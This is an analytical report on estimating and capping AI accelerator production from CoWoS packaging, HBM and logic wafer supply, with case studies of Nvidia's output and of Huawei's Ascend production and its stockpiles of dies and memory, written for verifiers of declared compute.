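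The conversion is also useful for export policy. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, recent US licensing rules for the H200 require evidence that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. At the yields above, a million H200s would use about 35,500 CoWoS wafers and $2.2 billion of HBM, which is enough packaging for 398,000 B300s and enough memory for 404,000. Those B300s would provide about a million H100e, as much as the H200s. So when TSMC and the memory makers have no spare capacity, each H200 made for China reduces the computing power available to other customers by roughly the H200's own rated amount.

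### The general form

Real factories make many chips at once, and a verifier wants the largest total over every possible combination. That is a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a total under fixed limits. If x_i is the number of chips of type i, the problem is:

maximise Σ c_i x_i

subject to

Σ n_i x_i ÷ (d_i y_i q_i) ≤ W (logic wafers)

Σ x_i ÷ (p_i q_i) ≤ C (CoWoS wafers)

Σ g_i x_i ÷ q_i ≤ M (gigabytes of HBM)

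x_i ≥ 0

Here c is the chip's H100e rating, n is the number of dies it contains and g is its memory in gigabytes. A wafer holds d dies or p packages, and y and q are the die and packaging yields. If some chips use 3 nm wafers and others 5 nm, each process needs its own logic limit.

A mix of chips can provide more total computing power than any single chip. One favourable set of assumptions for 2025 is 690,000 CoWoS wafers, $36 billion of HBM at $14 per gigabyte, and packaging yields of 95 percent for the B300 and 99 percent for the H100. Under these assumptions, making only B300s gives 21.4 million H100e and leaves some packaging unused, while making only H100s gives 19.8 million and leaves memory unused. The best mix of the two is 7.5 million B300s and 3.5 million H100s, which uses all the packaging and memory and gives 22.6 million H100e. If B200s are also possible, making only B200s gives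 the highest total, 23.2 million H100e, because they match the B300's computing power with two thirds of the memory.

The solution also shows which missing data would matter. When B200s are the best choice, each additional CoWoS wafer adds about 34 H100e, so 10,000 unreported wafers, under 2 percent of the year's capacity, could allow about 340,000 H100e of undeclared compute. Unreported HBM would add nothing without more packaging capacity.

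H100e is only one possible measure to maximise. A verifier worried about inference could replace c with memory bandwidth, or with a score from Epoch AI's index of inference performance. The choice of measure can change which chips give the highest total. For example, a manufacturer that could make only H100s or only H200s in 2025 would get more arithmetic from H100s, but 27 percent more total memory bandwidth from H200s, even with 12 percent fewer chips.

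An upper bound should probably treat CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L capacity as one pool. In *Morgan Stanley*, Saleem reports the bank's view that Nvidia could convert CoWoS-S capacity that AMD and Broadcom had given up. Conversion presumably takes time, so an estimate of one quarter's output should count the two separately.

### Favourable yields and likely yields

A verifier calculating a ceiling should use the best yields that the factory could plausibly have achieved, rather than the most likely yields, which suit an estimate of actual production. Assuming too low a yield leaves real chips out of the count. If TSMC's packaging yield was 95 percent in 2025 and a verifier assumed 80 percent, the B200 ceiling would be too low by 1.35 million chips, or about 3.4 million H100e, which is many times the size of any cluster an inspector is likely to be looking for.

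The favourable assumptions above give a ceiling of 9.2 million B200s, 27 percent more than the likely figure of 7.2 million. About two thirds of the increase comes from the higher yield and the rest from the higher capacity. A packaging yield of 100 percent would raise the ceiling to 9.7 million. For a mature process, assuming that every package works therefore raises a verifier's ceiling only slightly, and it avoids an argument about trade secrets.

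Capacity forecasts can be wrong by far more than yield estimates. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* cites an August 2023 forecast that industry-wide CoWoS capacity would be at most 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 360,000 over the year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone used 377,000.

An analyst who calculates a median for each uncertain limit and takes the smallest as the best estimate will overestimate production. Suppose the packaging and memory limits each have a median of 7 million accelerators and their errors are independent. Each limit has a 50 percent chance of being above 7 million, but the chance that both are is only 25 percent. The smaller limit therefore has a 75 percent chance of being below 7 million, so its median must be lower than 7 million. If both limits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the median of the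 smaller one is about 5 percent below 7 million. With three such limits, it is about 8 percent below.

The error is small when one limit is far below the others, as for the B200, and larger when two are close together, as for the B300. Errors that move all three limits together, such as a wrong packaging yield, do not contribute to it. The usual remedy is to draw random values for every input, take the smallest limit in each draw and report the median. Epoch AI's simulations already draw each input separately, although they do so to estimate shares of supply rather than a ceiling.

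The maximum is easier to calculate because a verifier needs a reliable upper limit on only one of the three inputs. If CoWoS capacity can't have exceeded 690,000 wafers, accelerator production can't have exceeded what those wafers allow, even if the memory estimate is wrong. The best input to focus on is one with a low limit and good evidence for it.

That single limit must include every source of the input, and parts left over from earlier years as well as new supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia used Amkor, not TSMC, to package H200s destined for China. Nvidia also held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU share of raw materials was HBM. That would be $1.4 billion of memory, enough for about 260,000 B300s at an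 80 percent packaging yield. A ceiling for 2026 has to include this memory as well as the memory sold that year.

### How far the ceiling exceeds actual sales

The ceiling is well above estimated sales. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold about 9.3 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. TSMC would have packaged those chips roughly eight weeks before sale, and interpolating between the highest published capacity figures gives about 428,000 CoWoS wafers for that earlier period. If all of those wafers had been used for B200s at a 95 percent yield, they would have produced 14.4 million H100e, 56 percent more than the companies sold. With midpoint capacity figures and an 80 percent yield, the total would have been 11.4 million, or 23 percent more than sales.

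Most of that difference probably has innocent explanations. Some packaging lines stood idle or served other customers, and Nvidia built chips that it hadn't yet sold. Many chips also provided much less computing power per CoWoS wafer than the B200. By de Vries-Gao's count, a wafer holds 12 of AMD's MI300 chips, or about 16 H100e before losses, compared with 35 H100e for a wafer of B200s. The H20 is an extreme case. Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States restricted their sale in April 2025. If 29 fit on a wafer, like other chips of their generation, making them took about 23,000 CoWoS wafers and produced less than 100,000 H100e. The same number of H200s would have provided about 650,000 H100e.

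A verifier who knows that a company made those H20s can add a minimum number of them to the linear programme, which lowers the ceiling. Without this information, the verifier must assume that every wafer went to the chip with the most computing power. Reliable records of which chips a factory made would probably reduce the gap more than better estimates of its yield.

### De Vries-Gao's estimate for 2023 and 2024

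De Vries-Gao used packaging capacity to estimate AI's electricity demand, because technology companies do not report that demand separately. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. De Vries-Gao multiplied Nvidia's and AMD's shares of that capacity by the number of packages that fit on a wafer, and assumed that nearly all packages other than Blackwell's worked.

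For Nvidia in 2024, the calculation starts from a 48 percent share, or 158,059 wafers. Subtracting 43,000 wafers for Blackwell leaves 115,059. At 29 chips per wafer, that is enough for 3.34 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. The table compares the results with Epoch AI's sales estimates, which are based mainly on company revenue. Its Ampere row covers the generation before Hopper.

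| Nvidia chips | De Vries-Gao, from packaging | Epoch AI, from sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere, 2023 | 774,000 | 286,000 |
| Hopper, 2023 | 802,000 | 1,006,000 |
| Hopper, 2024 | 3,337,000 | 3,635,000 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 301,000 | 201,000 |
| Total | 5,213,000 | 5,128,000 |

The totals differ by less than 2 percent, but this overstates the accuracy of both methods, because the individual rows differ much more and their errors happen to cancel. De Vries-Gao split Nvidia's 2023 packaging equally between Ampere and Hopper, which seems to have given Ampere far too much. The split matters when counting computing power, because an A100, the main Ampere chip, provides only about a third as much as an H100.

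The 2024 figure for Hopper would have failed as a ceiling, because Nvidia sold about 300,000 more than that. The most likely cause is that de Vries-Gao underestimated Nvidia's share of packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 187,000 CoWoS wafers that year, 18 percent more than de Vries-Gao assumed. As with Trainium2, a true ceiling would have to assume that Nvidia used all the packaging except what other customers demonstrably took. De Vries-Gao didn't need a ceiling, because the paper's aim was to estimate the likely scale of electricity use.

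Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) applied similar limits to future years, treating chip manufacturing as one of four possible constraints on the growth of AI training. According to The Decoder, it found that packaging and memory would allow about 100 million H100e for AI training by 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the 2025 ceiling of 23.2 million H100e, which covers one year's production for all uses.

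### How the binding input moved

The share of each input that went to AI chips shows which input was scarce in practice. The table shows the four American designers' combined use, based on Epoch AI's estimates. For the first two quarters, the HBM figures are world supply minus the part that Epoch AI could not attribute to these designers.

| Input | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
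| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Packaging became less scarce during 2025 because TSMC expanded its lines, while memory became scarcer as the designers switched to chips that need more of it. That year the four designers used about 90 percent of the world's HBM, up from 66 percent in 2024. Their share of advanced logic wafers rose only from 7 to 10 percent.

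That fits the worked examples, because memory supply limits B300 production, and Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025.

An input may have been scarce even if the four designers used a low share of it. Part of the HBM they didn't use in late 2024 went into Chinese stockpiles. Epoch AI also warns that the unattributed part of each supply can include idle capacity and errors in its model. In about 5 percent of its simulations for all of 2025, the four designers' estimated use of HBM exceeded the estimated supply.

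The shares depend on the method. A separate Epoch AI estimate for 2025 gives over 90 percent for CoWoS, instead of 87, and about 12 percent for logic. It compares the year's chips with components from a slightly earlier period, when supply was smaller. These differences are too small to change which input limits production, but a verifier who subtracted one estimate's production from the other's supply could mistake the discrepancy for hidden chips.

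Logic became much scarcer in 2026 because Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 percent of 3 nm output that year and 86 percent in 2027, including processors and networking chips for AI servers. In March they called wafer production capacity the dominant bottleneck, followed by memory, and said the packaging shortage was easing. Epoch AI wrote in May that the memory shortage would continue through 2027. The two forecasts are compatible. A ceiling for 2026 should include limits on logic, memory and packaging, because we can no longer assume that logic is five times more plentiful than packaging.

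The limits may also stay closer together than before. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC considers 3 nm supply when planning its packaging, since it has no reason to build CoWoS lines for dies it can't make. The error from taking the smallest of three medians grows as the limits converge.

Manufacturers can also move capacity between products, so the logic and memory limits are less firm than they seem. Chiam and colleagues calculate that diverting a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs, if packaging and memory were available. Cutting shipments of consumer devices by 25 percent would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed capacity could supply only about a quarter of that demand.

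The smartphone figures also imply that a 3 nm wafer yields about 6 Rubins, while the logic formula gives about 15 B200s per 5 nm wafer. Lower yields may explain some of the difference, but Rubin systems also need 3 nm wafers for their central processors and network switches. Applying the B200's figures to Rubin would give a safe upper limit, but it could be more than twice the number of usable chips.

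## Huawei's output and its stockpiles of dies and memory

Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, and doesn't publish how many it makes. Its suppliers disclose little more, so analysts have to estimate how many wafers SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, turns into Ascend dies. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, has begun to make HBM but doesn't mention it in its stock-market prospectus, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

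An analyst can still calculate the maximum number of chips from the part that runs out first. But for 2026, a maximum based only on parts made in China that year would have missed most of the accelerators Huawei probably made, because the company had stockpiled foreign parts and seems to have designed a new chip around a more plentiful kind of memory.

### Chinese parts made in 2026

Grunewald (2026) calculated how many Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, China could build from parts it made in 2026. The calculation assumes that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, that Huawei gets 75 percent of them, and that it uses half of its share for AI chips:

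60,000 × 12 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 270,000 wafers

Assuming die yields of 35 to 65 percent, Grunewald estimates about 9.4 million working dies, or 35 per wafer. Each 910C contains two dies and eight HBM stacks. Grunewald assumes that 70 percent of packages work and forecasts about 7 million stacks of Chinese HBM for the year.

Logic: 9.4 million × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 3.3 million chips

Memory: 7 million × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 610,000 chips

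Grunewald's own estimate is that memory supply allows about 590,000 chips, presumably because the stack forecast was slightly below 7 million before rounding. With either figure, memory is the limit, since there is enough logic for more than five times as many chips.

Memory would remain the tighter limit even if the logic figure were badly wrong. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, so about 77 fit on a wafer, and yields of 35 and 65 percent would give 7.3 million and 13.5 million dies. Estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in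 two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. At 20,000 wafers a month, the logic limit would fall to 1.1 million chips, still almost twice the memory limit.

Huawei planned to use far fewer dies than Grunewald's total of 9.4 million. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report that the company aimed for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and at most 1.6 million Ascend dies, about a sixth of that total, including dies already in stock. The plan doesn't show that SMIC couldn't make more, because a company short of memory has little reason to make dies it can't use. But the low target could also reflect production problems, since Bloomberg's sources described yields as disappointing.

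### How much HBM CXMT can make

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per 910C, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 only if no packages fail, so their conversion seems to leave out failures. Grunewald's conversion accounts for them, and the table puts both forecasts on the same basis.

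| Forecast for 2026 | HBM stacks | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if 70% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| Grunewald | about 7 million | 840,000 | 590,000 |

The published chip figures, 250,000 to 300,000 and 590,000, differ by about a factor of two. If both treated packaging the same way, they would differ by more than a factor of three, so the published figures understate the disagreement about memory.

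Much of that disagreement could come from timing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and would use about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. At that rate for all of 2026, CXMT would use 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI, in a September 2026 report on Huawei's production, assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so accelerators finished in 2026 use memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI finds that these two adjustments cut Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, which is equivalent to using about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000.

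CXMT also wastes most of the DRAM it makes for HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. At that rate, CXMT has to make about 33 dies for each working stack of eight. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, sources told Reuters in October 2026 that CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a newer generation, was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Zakaria reported in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that some experts expected CXMT's HBM3 yield to stay below 40 percent until the second half of 2026. These estimates are fairly consistent, but a verifier calculating a ceiling should use at least 40 percent, which gives 60 percent more stacks per wafer than 25 percent.

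CXMT decides how many wafers to assign to HBM partly on business grounds. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the 30,000 for HBM would be less than a tenth of the total. Ordinary DRAM currently earns CXMT higher margins than HBM and needs less wafer capacity per bit. A government that cared more about AI chips than profits could order CXMT to switch to HBM faster, and Wang and colleagues already assume some government pressure to do so.

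Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafers, but in 2025 CXMT hadn't installed the equipment to convert its production lines. The lack of equipment probably limits short-term output more than wafer capacity does. That shortage may ease in 2027, because CXMT expects to finish an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

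### The dies from TSMC

The calculations so far count only Chinese parts made in 2026. Dies and memory can be stored for years, so a ceiling also has to include stored and imported parts. Huawei entered 2025 with large stocks of both.

US rules prevented TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei got around them by ordering through front companies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, report that it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, and they put the total at 2.9 million dies. They calculate that this was enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. That calculation uses every die, so it assumes no packaging losses. If Huawei had used all the dies for 910Cs, it could have made 1.45 million without losses, or about 1 million at Grunewald's packaging yield of 70 percent.

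The price and the number of dies are at least compatible. At 77 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 37,700 wafers, so Huawei would have paid at most about $13,300 per wafer. As expected, that is below the price of TSMC's newer 5 nm wafers.

Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 that Huawei would use up the TSMC dies within nine months. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain at least 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million. The TSMC dies alone could have covered both years of production, with about 400,000 left over.

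SMIC also made dies in those years. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce about 2.5 million in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. On that forecast, Huawei would have entered 2026 with up to 2.9 million unused dies, as many as TSMC had supplied. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026, which includes stock, suggests that the surplus was much smaller. But even a modest surplus matters to a verifier, because Huawei could use newly acquired memory to make chips without waiting for SMIC to make more dies.

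### The memory stockpile

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Grunewald expects China to make that many in all of 2026. Samsung's direct shipments totaled 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers and channels brought the stockpile to about 13 million.

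Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks would make 1.6 million 910Cs, again assuming no packaging losses. At a 70 percent yield, those stacks would make 1.1 million, and the 7 million stacks from December alone would make about 610,000.

Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory were roughly matched. The 910B and 910C both use four memory stacks per die, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies needed 11.6 million stacks, whatever the mix of chips. Once SMIC added its own dies, memory became the scarcer part.

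Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, that it had made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs since late 2024, and that 80 percent of packages worked:

Received: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks

Used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks

Left: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks

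Chips: 2.8 million × 0.80 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Huawei's leftover stacks would make 150,000 chips if it received 70 percent of the stacks, and 410,000 if it received 90 percent. Changing the packaging yield to 70 or 90 percent happens to give the same range.

It also depends on how many chips Huawei made in 2025, which is disputed. Epoch AI's total of 800,000 is close to that of Patel and colleagues. But Bloomberg's sources described the plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026 as twice the previous year's output, which implies only 300,000 in 2025. Patel and colleagues also mention a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, which they consider far too low.

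In September 2026, Huawei claimed that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C super-nodes, which are groups of tightly linked chips (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*; TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each has the standard 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 910Cs. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates unless production rose sharply in 2026. It is also well below the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025 alone, but Huawei also sells 910Cs outside super-nodes, so its claim and their estimate could both be right.

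A verifier can avoid part of this problem by limiting Huawei's cumulative output over several years, which is more reliable than a limit for 2026 alone. Lower past output leaves more memory for later production. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs before 2026, the same formula leaves enough memory for 590,000 more. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, Huawei's share of the stockpile could support about 1.04 million 910Cs in total, regardless of when it made them.

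### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI calculated this by assigning each source of memory to the chip that can use it.

The stockpile consists mostly of HBM2E, an older generation that fits the 910C. Epoch AI also estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stored memory in that year's 910Cs, leaving enough stored HBM for another 150,000 910Cs. Adding those to the 280,000 above gives 430,000. The newer Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT needs faster memory, which Epoch AI expects to come from CXMT, from a smaller Chinese company called XMC, and from smuggling. The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM.

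The last column of the table shows each chip count multiplied by the chip's rating, which is about 0.5 H100e for either version of the 950 and 0.77 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably ordinary DRAM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile, with HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

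The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. Only 16 percent of the chips used Chinese HBM, and they provided about 14 percent of the computing power. A verifier who had treated the supply of Chinese HBM as the limit on output would have missed more than 1.2 million accelerators.

Patel and colleagues offered their 250,000 to 300,000 as a forecast of what would happen if Huawei had no foreign HBM, not as a ceiling. They expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, a year earlier than Epoch AI does. They also considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for the leading language models and for running models on a large scale. That may be right about quality, but it was the wrong test for a verifier, because slower accelerators still add compute and Huawei could sell them for the work they did well.

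Epoch AI's total is uncertain. Half of it is Huawei's reported production target for the 950PR rather than an estimate of what it actually made. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure presumably comes from the same company plans. Epoch AI takes its estimates of CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, which published both Patel's and Wang's articles, so agreement among these sources about Chinese HBM isn't independent confirmation.

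The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI takes the unusual rise in revenue at two distributors alleged to have diverted Samsung HBM, treats it as smuggling revenue, and divides by $15 per gigabyte. The Standard reports that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. The estimate could also be too low, because the two distributors' accounts don't include shipments through anyone else. Chinese companies have also recovered HBM from products that suppliers could legally export to China.

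Reports from late 2026 also leave the 950DT's timing in doubt. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, a weak source, claims that Huawei was still testing its 950DT training systems and would begin bulk deliveries at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026) relays a DigiTimes report that both versions of the 950 had gone on sale in South Korea by late November. A company can take orders before it can deliver in volume, so the reports don't necessarily conflict. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 total would fall to about 1.2 million chips and 710,000 H100e, but the memory would still exist and the chips would count toward 2027. Any total for China must also exclude the chips sold to South Korea.

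### Memory other than HBM

The 950PR matters most to the method because it may disprove the assumption that an accelerator needs HBM. Epoch AI infers that it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The chip reads its memory at 1.6 TB/s, half the speed of the 910C. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

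The 950PR's slower memory suits prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's whole prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Prefill does more arithmetic than decode for each byte it reads, so slower memory delays it less. Huawei can use 950PRs for prefill and save its scarce HBM for 950DTs, which handle decode.

Tom's Hardware's November survey of Chinese memory makers contradicts this. It describes the Atlas 350, a card built around the 950PR, as carrying 112 GB of HBM, and quotes Huawei's statement that it would offer "two proprietary HBMs". Huawei hasn't said who makes them. The supply figures support Epoch AI's reading. At 112 GB each, 750,000 cards would need 84 million gigabytes, or 5.3 million stacks of the 16 GB type in Huawei's stockpile. That is more than twice what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make all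 year, and the Tom's Hardware survey itself concludes that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Huawei may be using the name HBM for a custom memory that doesn't follow the industry standard. Otherwise, either Huawei will make far fewer 950PRs than planned or it has a large source of HBM that outside analysts have missed.

If the 950PR does use ordinary DRAM, HBM supply no longer limits the number of accelerators, and a verifier has to go back to logic. The 950's two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each, so 137 fit on a wafer instead of 77. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. Grunewald's 35 working dies per wafer imply a yield of about 45 percent for the 910C's die, and the same density of defects would give about 62 percent for the 950's. Grunewald's 270,000 wafers would then produce:

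270,000 × 137 × 0.62 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 8 million chips

Eight million 950PRs would equal about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for all of Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei almost certainly couldn't have made that many. The chips would need about a billion gigabytes of DRAM, which CXMT would have to divert from phone and computer makers, and the 950 uses a newer SMIC process that may have more defects. But a verifier who can't rule out the use of slower memory has to start from this ceiling and then look for evidence that SMIC's wafers, packaging or ordinary DRAM limited output further. The disagreement between 20,000 and 60,000 SMIC wafers a month made no difference to the 910C calculation, but it changes this ceiling threefold.

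Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company will use slow memory in later chips, although it notes that a severe shortage could change those plans. A shortage already exists. Reuters found in September that Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies had raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

### How Huawei compares with Nvidia

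Even with every source of memory included, Huawei produces little compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be less than 4 percent of that, or at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals. The forecast that missed most of Huawei's chips would therefore lead to the same conclusion about whether Huawei is catching up with Nvidia.

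The error is large for an inspector, because the chips without Chinese HBM add up to about 750,000 H100e, enough for seven hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s each. These chips are probably less useful in practice than Nvidia chips with the same H100e rating, because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

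Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5 percent of the total for Nvidia's 2026 output. Chips with Chinese HBM provide a quarter of Huawei's bandwidth, compared with a seventh of its computing power.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stockpile in 2026 and then depend on Chinese and smuggled HBM. Epoch's main forecast leaves out smuggling and uses wafer estimates by Wang and colleagues, in which CXMT's HBM production rises to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In the forecast, Huawei's share of that memory falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. The forecast also has XMC supplying a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it to Huawei. This is doubtful because Tom's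 Hardware found no confirmation that XMC's HBM line had begun production.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold, from 120,000 H100e in 2026 to roughly a million in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year. In 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to nine times. More Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei less than it first appears.

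Launching new chips sooner wouldn't necessarily help either. Huawei announced in September that it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets* (2026). City News Service reports that the 960 series is three quarters ahead of schedule and doubles performance. If a chip with twice the performance also needs twice the memory, a fixed supply of HBM supports the same total computing power.

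Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it obtained from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

For 2030 it offers only a rough scenario, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month. In this scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These figures depend heavily on guesses about the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. A verifier would still have to account for far more Huawei chips than in 2026, and very few of them would come from the foreign stockpiles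 that most complicated the 2026 count.

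## Subtracting declared chips and judging the remainder

A verifier subtracts declared chips and chips that no longer exist from estimated production, then decides whether the remainder is evidence of undeclared chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales dataset, the six chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. One percent of that is 200,000 H100e, enough for two hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s. Shipping delays, unsold stock, broken chips and pricing mistakes can each cause a larger discrepancy.

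### Matching production dates to sales dates

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components dataset assumes that TSMC finishes an accelerator's logic wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the accelerator, and that packaging, which also uses up the memory, starts about 8 weeks before the sale. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic to the quarter before the sale and 3/13 to the quarter of the sale. For packaging and memory, it uses a rounder split of two thirds and one third.

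Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, so on this split TSMC began packaging 361,000 of them in the second quarter. A verifier who dated all 541,000 to the third quarter would overestimate the second quarter's spare packaging capacity by 361,000 chips.

The delays are uncertain. Epoch AI gives 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 14 for logic. Its sales estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 3.7 million H100e, or 285,000 a week. Each week of error in the assumed delay therefore changes the result by about 285,000 H100e, and moving the start of packaging from 6 weeks before sale to 10 changes it by 1.1 million. This error doesn't accumulate, because chips missing from one quarter are counted in the next, but it grows as sales grow.

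Buyers also take time to install chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership dataset estimates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and had 781,000 of them running. The other 71,000 were waiting for data centres with power. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave took about three months to install new chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. If every buyer took five weeks and sales continued at the third quarter's pace, about 1.4 million H100e would be sold but not yet running. Owners should therefore declare every chip they have received, whether or not it is running.

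The count's closing date also affects its uncertainty. Chips packaged in December 2025 mostly went on sale in 2026, so Epoch AI had to project early 2026 sales to estimate late 2025 production. Its 90% interval for Google's chips in the first quarter of 2026 runs from 261,000 to 628,000. A verifier who can wait a few months for actual sales avoids most of this uncertainty.

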